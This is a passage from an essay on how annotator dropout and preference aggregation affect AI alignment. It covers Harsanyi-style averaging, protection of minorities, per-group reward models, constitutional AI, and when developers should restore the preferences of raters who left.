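Estimated preferences can be useful for a group even when they are wrong for its individual members. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people's judgments of privacy violations in six scenarios with those of language models built to imitate them. The correlation between individuals and their imitations was close to zero wherever it could be calculated. On average, though, people and imitations ranked the scenarios similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The imitations still rated the scenarios as much less of a violation than people did, which would be a serious error on a question that splits a panel almost evenly.

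The best reply is that ignoring people who leave also requires an estimate, because it assumes they would agree with those who stay. In the example panel, this means assuming that leavers would choose the candid answer 46.7% of the time, although they chose it 67.5% of the time in their first wave. The first-wave figure is the better estimate as long as they would now choose the candid answer more than 57.1% of the time, the midpoint between the two figures. Their support for candor could therefore fall by 10 percentage points before ignoring them became more accurate.

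This reply works well for the annotator who quit over pay, whose preferences probably had little to do with leaving. It works less well for the user who was offended by an answer, because that user's old ratings may predate it. A developer would have to ask that user, or new people with similar objections, what they prefer.

### An accurate average can still be unfair

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* sets out the classic argument for averaging, which comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that everyone's preferences are consistent enough to express as a utility, a number for how good each outcome is for that person. Suppose also that people share the same beliefs, that the AI system is equally consistent, and that it prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Its utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

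U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Harsanyi argued that everyone's preferences should get equal weight, because someone who did not know which person they would be should assign the same probability to being each one.

Pooled ratings do not produce this sum, because they record which answer people choose but not how much the choice matters to them. Suppose 90 people mildly enjoy a joke about an ethnic minority, gaining 1 point of utility each, while the ten members of that minority lose 20 points each. The joke changes Harsanyi's sum by 90 − 200 = −110, yet it wins 90% of the votes.

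If five of the ten had left in disgust, the joke would win 94.7% of the votes, and a perfect correction would bring its share back to 90%. Under the earlier assumptions, with β at 0.1, the model would choose the joke almost every time in both cases. A minority can therefore still lose every vote after the count is corrected for dropout.

One response is to keep the groups' preferences separate. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work that trains a reward model for each segment of the population, then optimises a mixture designed to protect the worst-served segment. Separate models make dropout less damaging. If group A in the example panel had its own reward model, the model would still learn the group's 80% preference for candor after membership fell from 500 to 200, provided the remaining members were typical of the group. The typical random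 error would be about 3 percentage points with 200 members and 13 with ten.

This approach needs fairly stable groups that the developer can identify, but people's preferences shift and it can be unclear who belongs to which group. The people a joke offends may share no characteristic that the developer has recorded. Separate models, like weights, cannot recover the preferences of a group whose members have all left. And if everyone has to receive the same answer, the developer still has to decide how much each group counts. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that combining people's views never removes the moral choice and "merely relocates it".

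Another option is to limit the harm that averaging can do. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) characterises rules that maximise total welfare while keeping harm to individuals or groups within set bounds. Such a bound could rule out the joke even if only one member of the minority remained on the panel, but the developer would need a way to learn how badly the joke hurt them.

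### Written principles have absentees too

A developer can rely less on pooled ratings by writing principles and having an AI model judge answers by them, a method called constitutional AI. Dropout does not directly weaken a written principle, so a rule against praising bad work still applies after everyone who asked for it has left the panel.

People who are absent when an AI model's principles are written can have less influence than people who leave a panel, because their absence lasts until someone revises the text. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), research on constitutional AI typically takes the principles as given, which in practice may often mean that a company's board chooses them. Developers can instead ask a representative group of the public to write them, but recruitment can miss some people and others can drop out.

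Broad principles also leave disagreements unresolved. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) found that people who value truthfulness define it in conflicting ways. If those with one definition are absent, the others may think they all agree.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a minimum standard that no preference can override, and acknowledges that this would exclude many preferences people hold. Such a standard could protect offended users without anyone having to estimate their views. Under this standard, developers also should not restore every leaver's preferences, since some people leave because a model refuses to do something harmful.

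### Experience or representativeness

Even if a population average treated minorities fairly, experienced raters might judge better than the public. A panel that lost its novices and kept its veterans would then be improving. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, provides a way to assess this objection by separating three roles that raters can have:

- **Extension:** raters apply the developer's own judgment to cases its staff have no time for.
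- **Evidence:** raters help the developer find out a fact, or what a community thinks.
- **Authority:** raters have a right to decide, as a random and representative sample of the public.

Coyne cites OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, as an example of extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". If that is the goal, there is no preference to restore when an annotator leaves, and the vendor only needs a replacement who applies the instructions well.

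Experience matters most when raters supply evidence about facts. Even then, a panel of veterans can miss harms. Coyne points out that people exposed to a harm may anticipate it when outsiders do not, so a developer looking for harms needs a wide range of raters. On contested values, long practice is a poor reason to give someone's view more weight, and veterans may simply have learned what the company rewards.

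Authority has the strictest requirements. Raters can have it only if they are selected randomly or representatively, and probably only if the developer also agrees to be bound by their decisions. A panel of volunteers from a freelance website has no such authority even before anyone leaves, so restoring the preferences of those who leave would not create any. Coyne also warns against advertising a model as reflecting the public's judgment while selecting raters who agree with the company, which makes the company appear to have handed over responsibility it still holds.

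### What follows for different tasks

Whether to restore a leaver's preferences therefore depends on both the reason for leaving and the kind of question.

| | Facts, such as a medication dose | Taste, such as an excited or neutral tone | Contested values, such as whether to take a political stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator who quit over pay | Find someone equally competent | Weight similar stayers, if the aim is to match public taste | Offer better pay and ask again |
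| User who left offended | Check whether the answer was wrong | Ask a sample of leavers, if the aim is to match public taste | Invite them back, accept refusals and recruit others who object |
| Annotator who failed accuracy checks | Leave the unreliable labels out | Keep their ratings if they were paying attention | Keep their say if they were paying attention |

On factual questions, a rater's judgment is only evidence of the correct answer. Restoring wrong labels because the rater belonged to an underrepresented group would make the model less accurate and would not help that group. This holds only if the vendor's check measured accuracy and not agreement with the majority.

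Developers have the most freedom in matters of taste. Coyne argues that they may choose their product's style, much as the owner of any product can, and have no moral duty to consult anyone. If so, they have no duty to restore the tastes of people who leave. But if a developer says that its chatbot's tone is the one people prefer, selective dropout can make that statement false.

Coyne treats offensiveness differently from tone because offensiveness depends on a community's standards. To learn those standards, a developer needs a panel that represents the community, including the kind of people who left because they were offended.

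On contested values, developers have the strongest reason to hear from people who left the panel and the weakest reason to estimate their views instead, because people have a claim to take part as well as to be counted correctly. A developer can still use weights to see that its panel has become one-sided, but weighting the remaining responses does not let the people who left take part.

A single answer can raise several of these questions at once. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. The result is a fact, but he thinks the public should have a say in whether the model refuses. He recommends collecting separate ratings for separate qualities, with different rules for choosing the raters. An annotator who keeps getting medication doses wrong could then lose their vote on doses but still vote on politics. Someone still has to decide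 how much each quality counts.
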